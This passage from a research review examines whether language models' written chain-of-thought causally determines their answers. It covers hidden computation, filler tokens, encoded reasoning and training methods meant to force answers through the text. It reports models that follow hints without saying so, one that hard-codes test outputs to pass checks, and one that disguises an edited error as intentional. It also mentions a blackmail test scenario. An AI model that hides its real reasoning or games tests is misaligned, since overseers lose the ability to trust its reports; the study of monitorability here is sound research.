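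The paraphrase group is a useful control only if the paraphrase preserves more than the literal meaning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) had another model paraphrase all the reasoning up to a chosen point. Expressions of doubt, such as "let me check", normally appeared in about 15% of sentences, but in only 8% of those the original model wrote after the paraphrase. Accuracy also fell more consistently than after any other intervention, including the insertion of false facts. By contrast, a correct step from another model could prompt the original model to write "Wait" before accepting it.

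A better paraphrase would change only the one sentence, keep its hedges and come from the model under study. Examples of the model's usual style may also help. When Wang and colleagues gave Opus five of its own ordinary responses to imitate while writing the inserted reasoning, detection fell from 34% to 6%.

The resampled group can also be used to test the inequalities. Let Z be 1 if the new sentence expresses doubt, and let M be 1 if the later reasoning drops the threat. If the share of runs that keep the threat in their reasoning but don't end in blackmail is higher after doubtful sentences, then doubt or something that accompanies it affected the answer without changing M. This conclusion assumes monotonicity, which could fail if doubt sometimes leads the model to defend its plan. The test also requires many draws. If 2% of new sentences express doubt, it takes about 5,000 draws to get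 100 doubtful ones.

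## Computation that never appears in the text

Editing a model's written reasoning changes the words it reads, but some of the computation that determines its answer never appears in the text. This computation can relate to the written reasoning in at least three ways. First, activations may carry the prompt's influence to the answer without passing through the text, which violates the exclusion restriction. Second, activations may settle the answer before the model starts writing, so that the model argues for that answer and then copies the conclusion. Exclusion with respect to the text can then hold even though the stated reasons didn't affect the answer. Third, the choice of words may carry information that a reader can't see, in which case exclusion holds but the reader is still misled.

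### Three invented programs

Three small, invented programs show how the tests distinguish these cases. Each answers the same 100 questions with B or C, and a hint raises its number of C answers from 10 to 50.

- The bypass program writes reasons that favour B on 90 questions and C on 10, with or without the hint. It answers accordingly, except that the hint makes it answer C on 40 of the questions where its reasons favour B.
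- The early-answer program picks an answer from the prompt, writes reasons for it, states it as a conclusion and copies the conclusion.
- The code program also picks an answer from the prompt, but it always writes the same even-handed reasons. It opens with "First" if it has picked C and "To begin" if it has picked B. Its last step looks only at the opening.

The table gives the number of answers that change in each test. For the inequalities, it gives the smallest number of direct effects consistent with the data, assuming monotonicity and taking M to be the option that the reasons favour.

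| Test | Bypass | Early answer | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the hint, keep the text written without it | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Inequalities | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Reverse the reasons, no hint in the prompt | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Reword the text, hint in the prompt | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Only the bypass program violates exclusion with respect to the full text, and the prompt swap detects all 40 cases of the violation. The bypass program is also the only one whose answers change to match its reasons when an experimenter reverses them. Someone who tested the programs only by editing their reasons, with no hint in the prompt, would therefore trust it most.

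The code program passes the swap but fails the inequalities, so the hint's influence is in the text but outside M. The same would happen if M had missed an ordinary argument. Rewording the text helps to distinguish a code from a missed argument, because it preserves the argument but destroys the code. Here the reworded text always opens with "To begin", so all 50 C answers become B.

Two of the programs pick their answers from the prompt by a fixed rule, because an ordinary model has only the prompt to use before it writes. Researchers can check whether the prompt alone settled the answer by running the same prompt many times. If half the runs end in B and half in C, and the model is almost certain of its answer once the text is complete, then the random draws made during the writing must have decided the answer.

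Encoded reasoning is the least documented of these arrangements. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) mention the worry that training could push models towards it, but their experiments are about hidden computation that accompanies meaningless text.

### When the answer becomes available

There is good evidence that small models work out the answer to multi-step arithmetic problems while they write. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". Three worked examples taught the models to write their steps in a fixed format, in this case B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6. The models got nearly every problem right.

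For each layer and token position, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the value of A or B from the model's activations. Before the reasoning began, the best probe for the final answer was right on only 18% to 26% of problems, depending on the model, and the best probe for the intermediate value B was right on 29% to 67%. During the reasoning, both accuracies rose above 93% in every model.

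A probe can miss a value that the activations encode in a more complicated way, so Kudo and colleagues also replaced some of Qwen2.5-7B's activations with those from a problem with different numbers. Replacing them at the relevant written steps could make the model give the other problem's answer, while replacing them at the original equations had little effect. This suggests that the model did not rely on a finished answer already encoded in the equations' activations.

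For questions that need less calculation, however, the answer can sometimes be predicted before the model writes any reasoning. In an experiment on Gemma-2 9B, researchers trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt for four yes/no tasks. On three of them, including judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, the probes predicted the model's eventual answer with an AUROC above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was lower on the fourth task, logical deduction.

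Even when a probe can predict the answer before the model writes its reasoning, the answer may still depend on that reasoning. To test this, the researchers pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. GPT-4 classified 69 of the resulting sports answers. In 34, the premises were true but the answer did not follow from them. For example, the model wrote that Wayne Rooney plays soccer and that touchdowns belong to American football, then accepted a sentence about Rooney throwing a touchdown. In 31, the model invented a premise to support the answer, such as that bicycle kicks are common in basketball.

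The Rooney answer resembles the bypass program's output, and the invented premise resembles the early-answer program's. But the push acted at every token, including the answer, so the experiment can't show which route an early leaning takes without it. The push may also have changed what the model treated as true about sport, in which case the model didn't make up the false premises to justify a conclusion.

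Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for internal features active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. In five models with up to 9 billion parameters, removing these shared features lowered the probability of the answer far more than removing the same number of other features. Some of the influential features never appeared as words in the text. The researchers treat a large drop as a sign of faithfulness, but they included only questions on which the direct and reasoned answers agreed. On such questions, the same result would follow if the model had the answer from the start and the reasoning added nothing.

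### An index of reliance on the text

The index in *Bypassing the Rationale* summarises, for each layer, the comparison between replacing activations at the reasoning tokens and replacing them elsewhere. Δ_text is the drop in the log-probability of a given answer when activations from a prompt without reasoning replace those at the reasoning tokens. Δ_control is the drop for equally many random positions elsewhere. Apart from safeguards against very small numbers, the index is

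max(0, Δ_text − Δ_control) / (Δ_text + Δ_control).

The index is 0.5 if the drop is 3 at the reasoning positions and 1 elsewhere, and 0 if the reasoning positions matter no more than the others.

On 20 school arithmetic problems, the index for DialoGPT-large, a chatbot model from 2019, ranged from 0 to 0.87 and was exactly 0 on five of them. On ten questions about common misconceptions, it never exceeded 0.01. These near-zero values are not evidence of a hidden route, because the misconception prompts labelled as containing reasoning contained only the sentence "Let's think step by step", with no argument for the answer to depend on or bypass. For the same reason, the gap between the two sets of questions doesn't show a difference between tasks that need reasoning and tasks that don't.

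The reasoning in the arithmetic prompts was a prepared solution, followed by the answer. The index therefore measures how much a supplied text supports a supplied answer, which may differ from how a model uses reasoning it writes itself. On 20 yes/no questions with prepared facts in the prompt, the index's average across layers ranged from 0 for Qwen3-4B to 0.12 for the highest-scoring model. *Bypassing the Rationale* acknowledges that even a true zero at one layer is ambiguous, because earlier layers may already have copied the content of the reasoning to other positions, in which case replacing the original positions changes nothing.

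### Dots in place of reasoning

Meaningless text is better suited to showing that a prompt can affect the answer without changing the written reasoning. If a model must produce 100 dots before it answers, the text is the same for every prompt, so any effect of the prompt on the answer must bypass the text. Researchers can then test whether the dots help the model calculate.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found no gain from replacing reasoning with dots. Other researchers showed that small networks could learn to use such filler, but only with special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that several newer commercial models benefit from filler without such training. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 45% of 907 mostly easy competition problems correctly when it had to answer immediately. Its accuracy rose to 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 were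 inserted between the problem and the answer. Dots, nonsense Latin and repeating the problem worked about as well.

Filler didn't help every model. On generated arithmetic, GPT-4.1 didn't improve, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 53% to 32%. Repeating the problem ten times instead of adding filler raised Gemini's accuracy to 68%.

Brauer and colleagues found larger gains in two very large open models. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's rose from 18% to 36%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, since activations at those positions can't depend on a later question. The reasoning model Kimi K2.5 wrote the filler itself in 71% of attempts, and in those attempts its accuracy rose from 29% without filler to 46% with 25 counting tokens.

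To see what happens at the dots, the researchers translated activations partway through the network into the tokens they would predict. For a question such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, the two numbers tended to become readable one after the other, at different dots. Their sum appeared in the late layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, the two numbers were often still readable, so in those cases it had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

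The researchers then tested whether the model used this information. They took 409 pairs of equation systems that differed in an intermediate value and copied the stored activations at 100 dots from one problem to the other. The source problem's answer rose from 236th to 15th in DeepSeek V3's ranking of possible next tokens. The model's answer changed in 35% of cases, but it matched the source problem's answer in only 6%. The activations at the dots therefore affect the answer, although copying them more often disrupts the calculation than produces the source problem's answer.

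Filler, such as a string of dots, gives a model more positions to calculate in, but not a longer sequence of steps. When a model writes an intermediate number, that number re-enters the network at the lowest layer, and further calculation can start from it. Writing a dot doesn't feed a result back in this way. Brauer and colleagues' measurements fit this account. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as in an immediate answer, but spread across the dots, whereas with written reasoning each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

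A reader can learn nothing from the dots alone, but a lot from the model's activations. Brauer and colleagues used another language model to interpret lists of candidate tokens, and recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases without training on known answers. These tasks had clear intermediate values to look for, which makes them easier to decode than, for example, a judgement about a job applicant.

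### Two routes to the same answer

If the text and the hidden computation are each enough to produce the answer, removing only one of them does not change the answer. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with two people who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if either person had not thrown, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock was a cause.

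Suppose a program answers C if its text argues for C or if the prompt contains a hint. Its text argues for C when the hint is present and for B when the hint is absent. In a run with the hint, the answer stays C if we delete the hint and keep the text, and also if we keep the hint and change the text to argue for B. A researcher who ran only the first test would conclude that the hint's whole effect passes through the text, and one who ran only the second would conclude that none of it does.

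Mueller recommends inserting possible causes as well as removing them. In this example, adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the text that argues for B changes the answer to C. This comparison alone shows that the written reasoning does not fully mediate the hint's effect, so a prompt swap should always include the reasoning written without the hint.

In a related case, a backup becomes active only when the main route fails. Researchers have found such backups among the internal components of language models, but Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated components in a large model that fully duplicate each other while both are active.

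*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) reports something like a backup for written steps. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add three-digit numbers in a standard format, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541" for 111 + 435. They then changed a digit, for example turning the second 511 into 611, and checked whether the next result became 641. Across 256 problems, the model followed such edits at this step only 21% of the time.

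They then fixed the model's attention, which determines how much it draws on each earlier token, to patterns from unedited runs on other problems, and the model followed the edit 73% of the time. With attention patterns from edited runs, it followed the edit only 15% of the time, so freezing attention was not enough to cause the increase. The edit itself apparently made the model rely less on the altered number and get the sum another way.

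An ordinary editing experiment would have suggested that this step hardly mattered, but the model may well have used it in unedited runs. The edit also affected the answer by a second route, by shifting the model's attention. The 73% is not a clean estimate of how much the model normally relies on the step either, because freezing attention may stop the model from checking a number it would ordinarily check.

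When the model could keep writing after an edit, the backup computation was sometimes visible. Kang and colleagues labelled 60 continuations by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 44 and followed it to a wrong answer in 2. In 8, it gave the right answer without acknowledging that its written reasoning led to a different one. In the other 6, it added a step that made the error look intentional. For example, after an edit changed 252 + 175 to 252 + 500, the model continued with "− 325" and reached the correct result, 427.

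### Do hard tasks close the hidden route?

If long calculations force a model to write down intermediate results, as nostalgebraist argues, a model should be unable to solve sufficiently hard tasks without relying on its written reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* contains the largest test of a related prediction, that errors in the text matter more on harder tasks. The researchers took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, inserted an error into one step, removed everything after that step and let the model continue. This gave 21,238 continuations for Gemma-2-9B. The table shows how often the error led to a wrong answer in that model and two others.

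| Collection | Gemma-2-9B: accuracy before the edits | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

The benchmarks received different kinds of error, but difficulty also mattered when the kind of error was the same. Altered numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. The exact BBH figure is doubtful because some correct answers were marked wrong. In a random sample checked by two people, the rate was 24% for BBH, 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order of the benchmarks stayed the same.

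These results show that errors in the text affect answers more on harder tasks, but they don't measure the hidden route. The model kept writing after the error, so when it reached the right answer on GSM8K, it may have redone the calculation in the text. A judge model labelled whether the model had silently ignored the error or corrected it, but the labels depended largely on the judge's instructions. Among all continuations that avoided a wrong answer, the share labelled as silent ranged from 4% to 89% across different instructions.

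Difficulty here also means low accuracy, and a question can be difficult in this sense without needing many steps. Among the MMLU subjects, errors led to wrong answers least often in high-school psychology (7.5%) and most often in "global facts" (53.7%). Questions about global facts mainly require knowledge. A model that doesn't know a fact may accept a false statement about it. The text then influences the answer, but this doesn't show that the model needed the text to calculate.

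A smaller project tested whether models are harder to mislead when they need to reason to reach the answer. It used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and added a misleading remark to each question, such as "I think the answer is C, but check". On multiple-choice questions where reasoning was largely optional, the remark changed between 4% and 41% of answers to the wrong one it suggested. On GSM8K, where the models had to calculate, it changed at most 2.2%. Gemma-3-4B was the most easily swayed on the multiple-choice questions and acknowledged the remark in only one of the 489 cases where it was swayed. The other two models acknowledged it about half the time.

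Necessity is only one possible reason for this contrast. A model can check a suggested number by calculating, but it can't check a suggested letter that way. A disturbed model is also more likely to land on a particular wrong answer when there are only a few options than when the answer could be any number. Because the hint changed almost no answers on GSM8K, there was almost no effect to trace, either through the text or around it. The result suggests that a wrong hint seldom overrides a calculation, but it doesn't show where the calculation takes place.

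How hard a question is also depends on the model. Gould, Ward and colleagues gave models more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks and didn't let them write any reasoning. They measured each model by how long a person typically needs for questions the model answers correctly half the time. According to *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, their summary of the work, GPT-5.5 reached about three minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. In the version published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, they note that models using written reasoning had improved about twice as fast on software tasks. They also note that some of their questions test recall, so the measure doesn't capture reasoning alone.

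Their median forecast was that models could exceed a time horizon of seven minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, has already done so. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solves nearly everything in the test suite. It improved markedly on sequential tasks, such as looking up an entry that points to another entry, where written reasoning should be most needed.

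This limits how far the experiments on small models apply. The models in the difficulty and misleading-remark studies had at most 9 billion parameters, and those tested by Kudo and colleagues had at most 34 billion. Astra may easily do internally two additions that such a model has to write down. Anyone who argues that a task forces a model to reason in the text should therefore test that model on that task without letting it write any reasoning, and again with filler after the question. A high score would show that the model can reach the answer without written reasoning, but not that it does so when it can write.

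## Training a model to answer from its reasoning alone

A developer can try to close any other route from the prompt to the answer instead of testing for one. The simplest way is to have one model read the prompt and write the reasoning, then give only the reasoning to a second model, which answers. A single model can do both if the developer removes the prompt before it answers. Either way, p(y | x, s) becomes p(y | s), so the exclusion restriction holds by construction for the complete text.

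### Removing the prompt

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applies this design to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One network writes an explanation and another predicts the label from that explanation alone, which slightly reduces accuracy.

Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, objected that such an explanation may still be a rationalisation, because the first network has to work out the correct label before it can explain it. People also tend to word explanations of contradictions differently from those of other labels, so the second network might recognise the label from the wording and ignore the argument. Kumar and Talukdar proposed writing an explanation for every possible label and having another network choose among them. But their main system also shows that network the original sentences,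 so it can use them directly to choose its answer.

Withholding the input need not reduce accuracy much. In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025), one model summarises what a student seems to know, and another predicts the student's answers to new questions from the summary alone. Its accuracy was typically within 2% of that achieved by predicting directly from the student's record, and the gap shrank as the summaries were allowed to be longer. Using the stronger model to write the summary worked better than using it to make the predictions.

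In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) train a single model both to write the reasoning and to answer from it. The model reads a question and writes its reasoning within a limit of 50 to 150 tokens, depending on the task. The software then removes the question, and the model's reward depends on how probable the correct answer is given the reasoning alone. For comparison, they train an otherwise identical model that can still see the question when it answers.

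| Task | Before training | Question visible | Question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |

Removing the question made little difference on three tasks but lowered scores by 6 points on GSM8K and 13 on MMLU. A simpler version of the training reached 62.2% on GSM8K, so most of the GSM8K gap may be due to the training algorithm.

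Deleting or garbling parts of the reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 9 points more in the model without the question than in its twin. This is unsurprising, because the twin could still use the question. The result confirms that the answer depends on the text but doesn't show that the text records how the model found the answer.

Viteri and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning had become a private code. As training progressed, Llama's reasoning made the correct answers more probable for three other models as well, including the much weaker GPT-2. This is good evidence against an elaborate code, but a text that stated the answer would also pass this check. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a model could compute the answer while reading the question and then write a justification. They consider this unlikely because their problems are too hard for the model to solve that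 way. This argument is weaker for models that can do more without written reasoning.

A model can also copy the question into its reasoning. The answer stage then depends only on the reasoning, but it can solve the problem from the copied question and ignore the rest.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that gives a reader enough to reach the answer without the question. They deleted any statement of the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counted as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B only to answer correctly, this sufficiency score fell on 17 of 40 tasks. Adding the score to the reward raised it without lowering accuracy. Part of the gain remained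 when they also deleted paraphrases of the question, so the model hadn't merely learned to copy the question.

Here, however, the question is missing only from GPT-4o-mini's input. Qwen still receives the question and can answer from it directly. The reward makes the reasoning more useful to a reader but doesn't ensure that Qwen relies on it.

### Completeness and the exclusion restriction

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, use a similar idea to train models that keep access to the prompt. Writing P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, they require three properties of faithful reasoning:

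- Sufficiency means that H(A | C) is low. This is the entropy of the answer given the reasoning, or how uncertain a reader of the reasoning would be about the answer.
- Completeness means that I(P; A | C) is close to zero. This is the conditional mutual information, or how much the prompt adds to what the reasoning already reveals about the answer.
- Necessity means that changing the reasoning changes the answer.

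Completeness is the exclusion restriction stated for a population of runs. The mutual information can be written as

I(P; A | C) = E[ D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) ) ],

where E averages over the prompts and reasoning texts that occur. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only if they are identical. Completeness is therefore perfect when, for every text that occurs, the answer has the same probabilities whichever prompt led to that text.

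With the complete text, this comes close to full mediation, because runs with the same prompt and text differ only in their random draws. But the average covers only combinations that occur, and long texts almost never repeat. Information theory gives the bound

I(P; A | C) ≤ H(P | C).

Once the reasoning text is known, the prompt can't add more information about the answer than the uncertainty that remains about the prompt. If each long text could have come from only one prompt, that uncertainty is zero and completeness is perfect, even for a model that ignores its reasoning. To learn whether the model uses its reasoning, the experimenter has to swap prompts or block the model's access to the prompt or the text.

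When M is a coarse feature of the text rather than the text itself, completeness and full mediation can each hold without the other. Direct effects that cancel out leave the probabilities unchanged, so completeness can hold when full mediation is false. Full mediation can also hold when completeness fails. Suppose the instruction "check your work" leads half of all runs to include a check, and M records only whether there is one. The runs in that half are right 40% of the time without a check and 90% with one. The other runs never check and are right 80% of the time under either prompt.

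Among runs without a check, accuracy is 60% under the original prompt and 80% under the new one, because the weaker runs now include a check. The prompt therefore helps predict the answer even when M is known, although the instruction affects answers only by prompting a check. The inequalities hold, as they should, since correct answers without a check fall from 60% to 40% of all runs and wrong ones from 40% to 10%. Unlike conditional independence, the inequalities allow for runs that change groups.

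### Masks and gradients as measures

Jia and colleagues estimate completeness by comparing the model's ordinary answer probabilities with those it produces when a mask prevents the answer tokens from attending to the prompt. The divergence between the two sets of probabilities measures the prompt's direct effect on the answer. To estimate necessity, they mask the reasoning instead. To estimate sufficiency, they use a separate model, so that the score reflects what an outside reader could infer.

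Information from a masked prompt can still reach the answer, because the answer tokens can draw on activations that the model computed at the reasoning tokens while the prompt was visible. A model that calculates while writing meaningless dots, as in Brauer and colleagues' experiments, could therefore still answer correctly with the prompt masked.

The gradient measures don't block anything. For each token t, Jia and colleagues calculate g_t, which is how strongly a tiny change in that token's numerical representation would affect the model's loss on the answer. They then compute

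direct effect = Σ_{t in P} g_t / Σ_t g_t and necessity = Σ_{t in C} g_t / Σ_t g_t,

where the sums in the denominators cover the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. If the sensitivities add up to 2 for the prompt, 6 for the reasoning and 2 for the answer, the direct effect is 0.2 and necessity is 0.6. Because the words of the reasoning stay fixed, the prompt's share includes influence that travels through activations at the reasoning tokens. But the shares also depend on length, since longer reasoning adds more terms to its sum.

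To check the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on exam questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures ranked Qwen higher, as expected.

The masked measure of necessity ranked the models in the opposite order, because hiding the reasoning changed Qwen's answers less. This may be because the hint was still in the prompt, so Qwen could use it even when the reasoning was hidden.

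The masked measure of the direct effect became unreliable when the model was nearly certain of its answers, as it often is after training. If a model is certain of its answer when it sees everything, the divergence is −ln q, where q is the probability it gives that answer with the mask applied. The divergence is 4.6 if q is 1% and 9.2 if q is 0.01%, so the score doubles even though the answer is very unlikely in both cases. In a model trained to repair code, Jia and colleagues found that the score rose and fell with the model's certainty. They rely mainly on the gradient measure because it varied more smoothly.

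This is weak evidence for the gradient measures. Even a random ranking would have an even chance of putting two models in the correct order, and these two differ in size and training as well as in how often they acknowledge hints. Acknowledging a hint is also different from having no direct route from input to answer.

### Four changes to training

Jia and colleagues train with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each prompt, a program scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes the better ones more likely. They keep the writing and scoring as they are and alter only the update, in one of four ways:

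- The update mask prevents answer tokens from attending to the prompt while the software calculates the update.
- The gradient mask leaves that calculation alone but stops the learning signal from travelling along the connections from answer to prompt, so that the update doesn't directly strengthen them.
- The reasoning-only gradient lets only the positions of the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the change in weights.
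- Adversarial training, which they call FACT, disturbs the internal representation of the prompt in the direction that most harms the model's performance, then calculates the update with the disturbance in place.

They first trained Gemma 3 1B on multiplication and division problems. Each prompt included a guess, attributed to a Stanford professor, that was correct 75% of the time. With ordinary training, accuracy levelled off at about 75%, which a model can reach by copying the guess. The model increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them. All four changes made the model mention the guess considerably more often. The reasoning-only gradient also gave much higher accuracy when the guess was wrong, so it seems to have reduced the model's reliance on the guess as well.

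Jia and colleagues then changed the guessed number either in the prompt or in the reasoning and compared how far the answer probabilities moved. They combined the two shifts into the score

(reasoning shift − prompt shift) / (reasoning shift + prompt shift).

Under ordinary training, the score became increasingly negative, meaning the prompt affected the answer more than the reasoning did. With the two masks and the reasoning-only gradient, the score stayed near or above zero. This is an improvement, but exclusion would require a score of 1. At zero, changing the prompt affects the answer as much as changing the reasoning does.

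In the code experiment, Gemma 3 4B received faulty programs and some of the tests they had to pass. The model soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, because it often wrote a table of the expected outputs instead of repairing the program. With ordinary training or the gradient mask, the model's reasoning almost never revealed the table. With the other three changes it did so much more often, and the pattern was the same in Gemma 3 12B, but none of these changes stopped the cheating.

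The published example suggests that the reasoning came to reveal the table because the model drafted its answer there. With the reasoning-only gradient, the model discusses empty inputs, introduces a corrected version, writes out the table and then repeats it as its answer. This is more a draft of the answer than an admission of cheating, and anyone reading the final code would have seen the table anyway. Drafting the answer in the reasoning would also be an easy way to improve all three properties, because the reasoning then reveals the answer, the prompt adds little and the model can copy from its draft.

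The mathematics experiment is a harder test because the training contained no hints. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 problems with either ordinary updates or the reasoning-only gradient, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. They left out the two masks because the memory required grows with the square of the text's length. The two versions were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. With ordinary training, the model became less and less likely to mention the hints it followed, but with the reasoning-only gradient, it mentioned them in its reasoning about 90% of the time.

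All four changes act only during training. Afterward, the model's answer tokens can attend to the whole prompt, so the direct route is still open and the model has only learned to use it less. Further tests, such as swapping prompts while keeping the reasoning the same, are needed to check whether it does so on a new kind of prompt.

### Keeping the mask in place during use

In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) keep the mask in place when the model answers. They define reasoning as faithful if the answer is independent of the instruction given the reasoning, which is the same condition as completeness. Their training examples include reasoning that supports a different answer, questions with a misleading opinion added, and reasoning with the question removed. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on easy science questions. "New question" is the share of answers that changed when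 they altered the question and kept the reasoning, and "dots" is the share that changed when they replaced the reasoning with dots.

| Version | Accuracy | New question | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 35.8% | 4.2% |
| Training only | 94.6% | 23.0% | 7.8% |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 1.8% | 61.0% |
| Training and mask | 94.4% | 0.2% | 63.6% |
| Training, question deleted | 93.8% | 20.2% | 37.4% |

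The mask accounts for nearly all of the change, and accuracy didn't fall. Wang and colleagues prefer masking the question to deleting it because masking preserves the activations at the reasoning tokens. They count any information in those activations as part of the reasoning, but for someone who reads only the text, it is hidden computation, and only deleting the question removes it. The last row is puzzling, since a new question shouldn't affect a model that can't see the question. The answer options stay in the prompt and the model samples its answers at random, which may explain some of the 20%.

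A further experiment suggests that the activations do carry information about the question even when it is masked. On yes/no questions, Wang and colleagues normally mask 80% of the question, because the model needs to know which claim it is judging. When they masked all of it, altering the question changed 65% of 500 answers. If the answer depended only on the text, the probabilities of yes and no would be the same for the original and altered questions, and two independent draws would be expected to differ at most half of the time. A rate of 65% is very unlikely to arise by chance.

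### From observation to action in robots

Researchers in robotics have adopted an even stricter definition. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, study models that look at a road, write some reasoning and then plan a car's path. The reasoning has three steps, which are a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a decision such as "turn right" (z₃). In a faithful model, according to their definition, the observation o leads to the action a through the chain

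p(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) p(z₂ | z₁) p(z₃ | z₂) p(a | z₃).

Under this definition, the action may depend only on the last reasoning step, and each step only on the one before it. This is stricter than exclusion, which would let the action depend on all of the reasoning. The definition also covers interventions, so if an experimenter changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the planned path must turn right.

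No practical driving model should satisfy this definition exactly. "Turn right" doesn't specify how sharp the bend is or where the kerb is, so a car that planned its path from those words alone would leave the road. The models that Foutter and colleagues train can still use the camera image to plan the path.

Because interventions are impractical in training, Foutter and colleagues reward consistency instead. They trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check five links, such as whether the justification follows from the scene and whether the path carries out the decision. They prove that a faithful model would pass every check if the critic's judgements were perfect, but note that a model can also pass them all without using its reasoning to choose its action.

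On about 20,000 German driving scenes, all five links were consistent in 61.4% of cases after training with Pinocchio, compared with 43.4% after training only for accurate paths. The average path error was about 4% larger with Pinocchio. Gemini 3.1 Pro both supplied the labels for training Pinocchio and judged the results, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases.

Foutter and colleagues also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 camera images. The model trained with Pinocchio recognised the hazard in its reasoning and responded with a matching path in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.5%) for the model trained only for accurate paths. These counts are too small to establish a difference. The reasoning could also change with the image. To test exclusion, they would have to show the model the image with the hazard, keep the reasoning it had written for the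 empty road, and see whether the car still braked.
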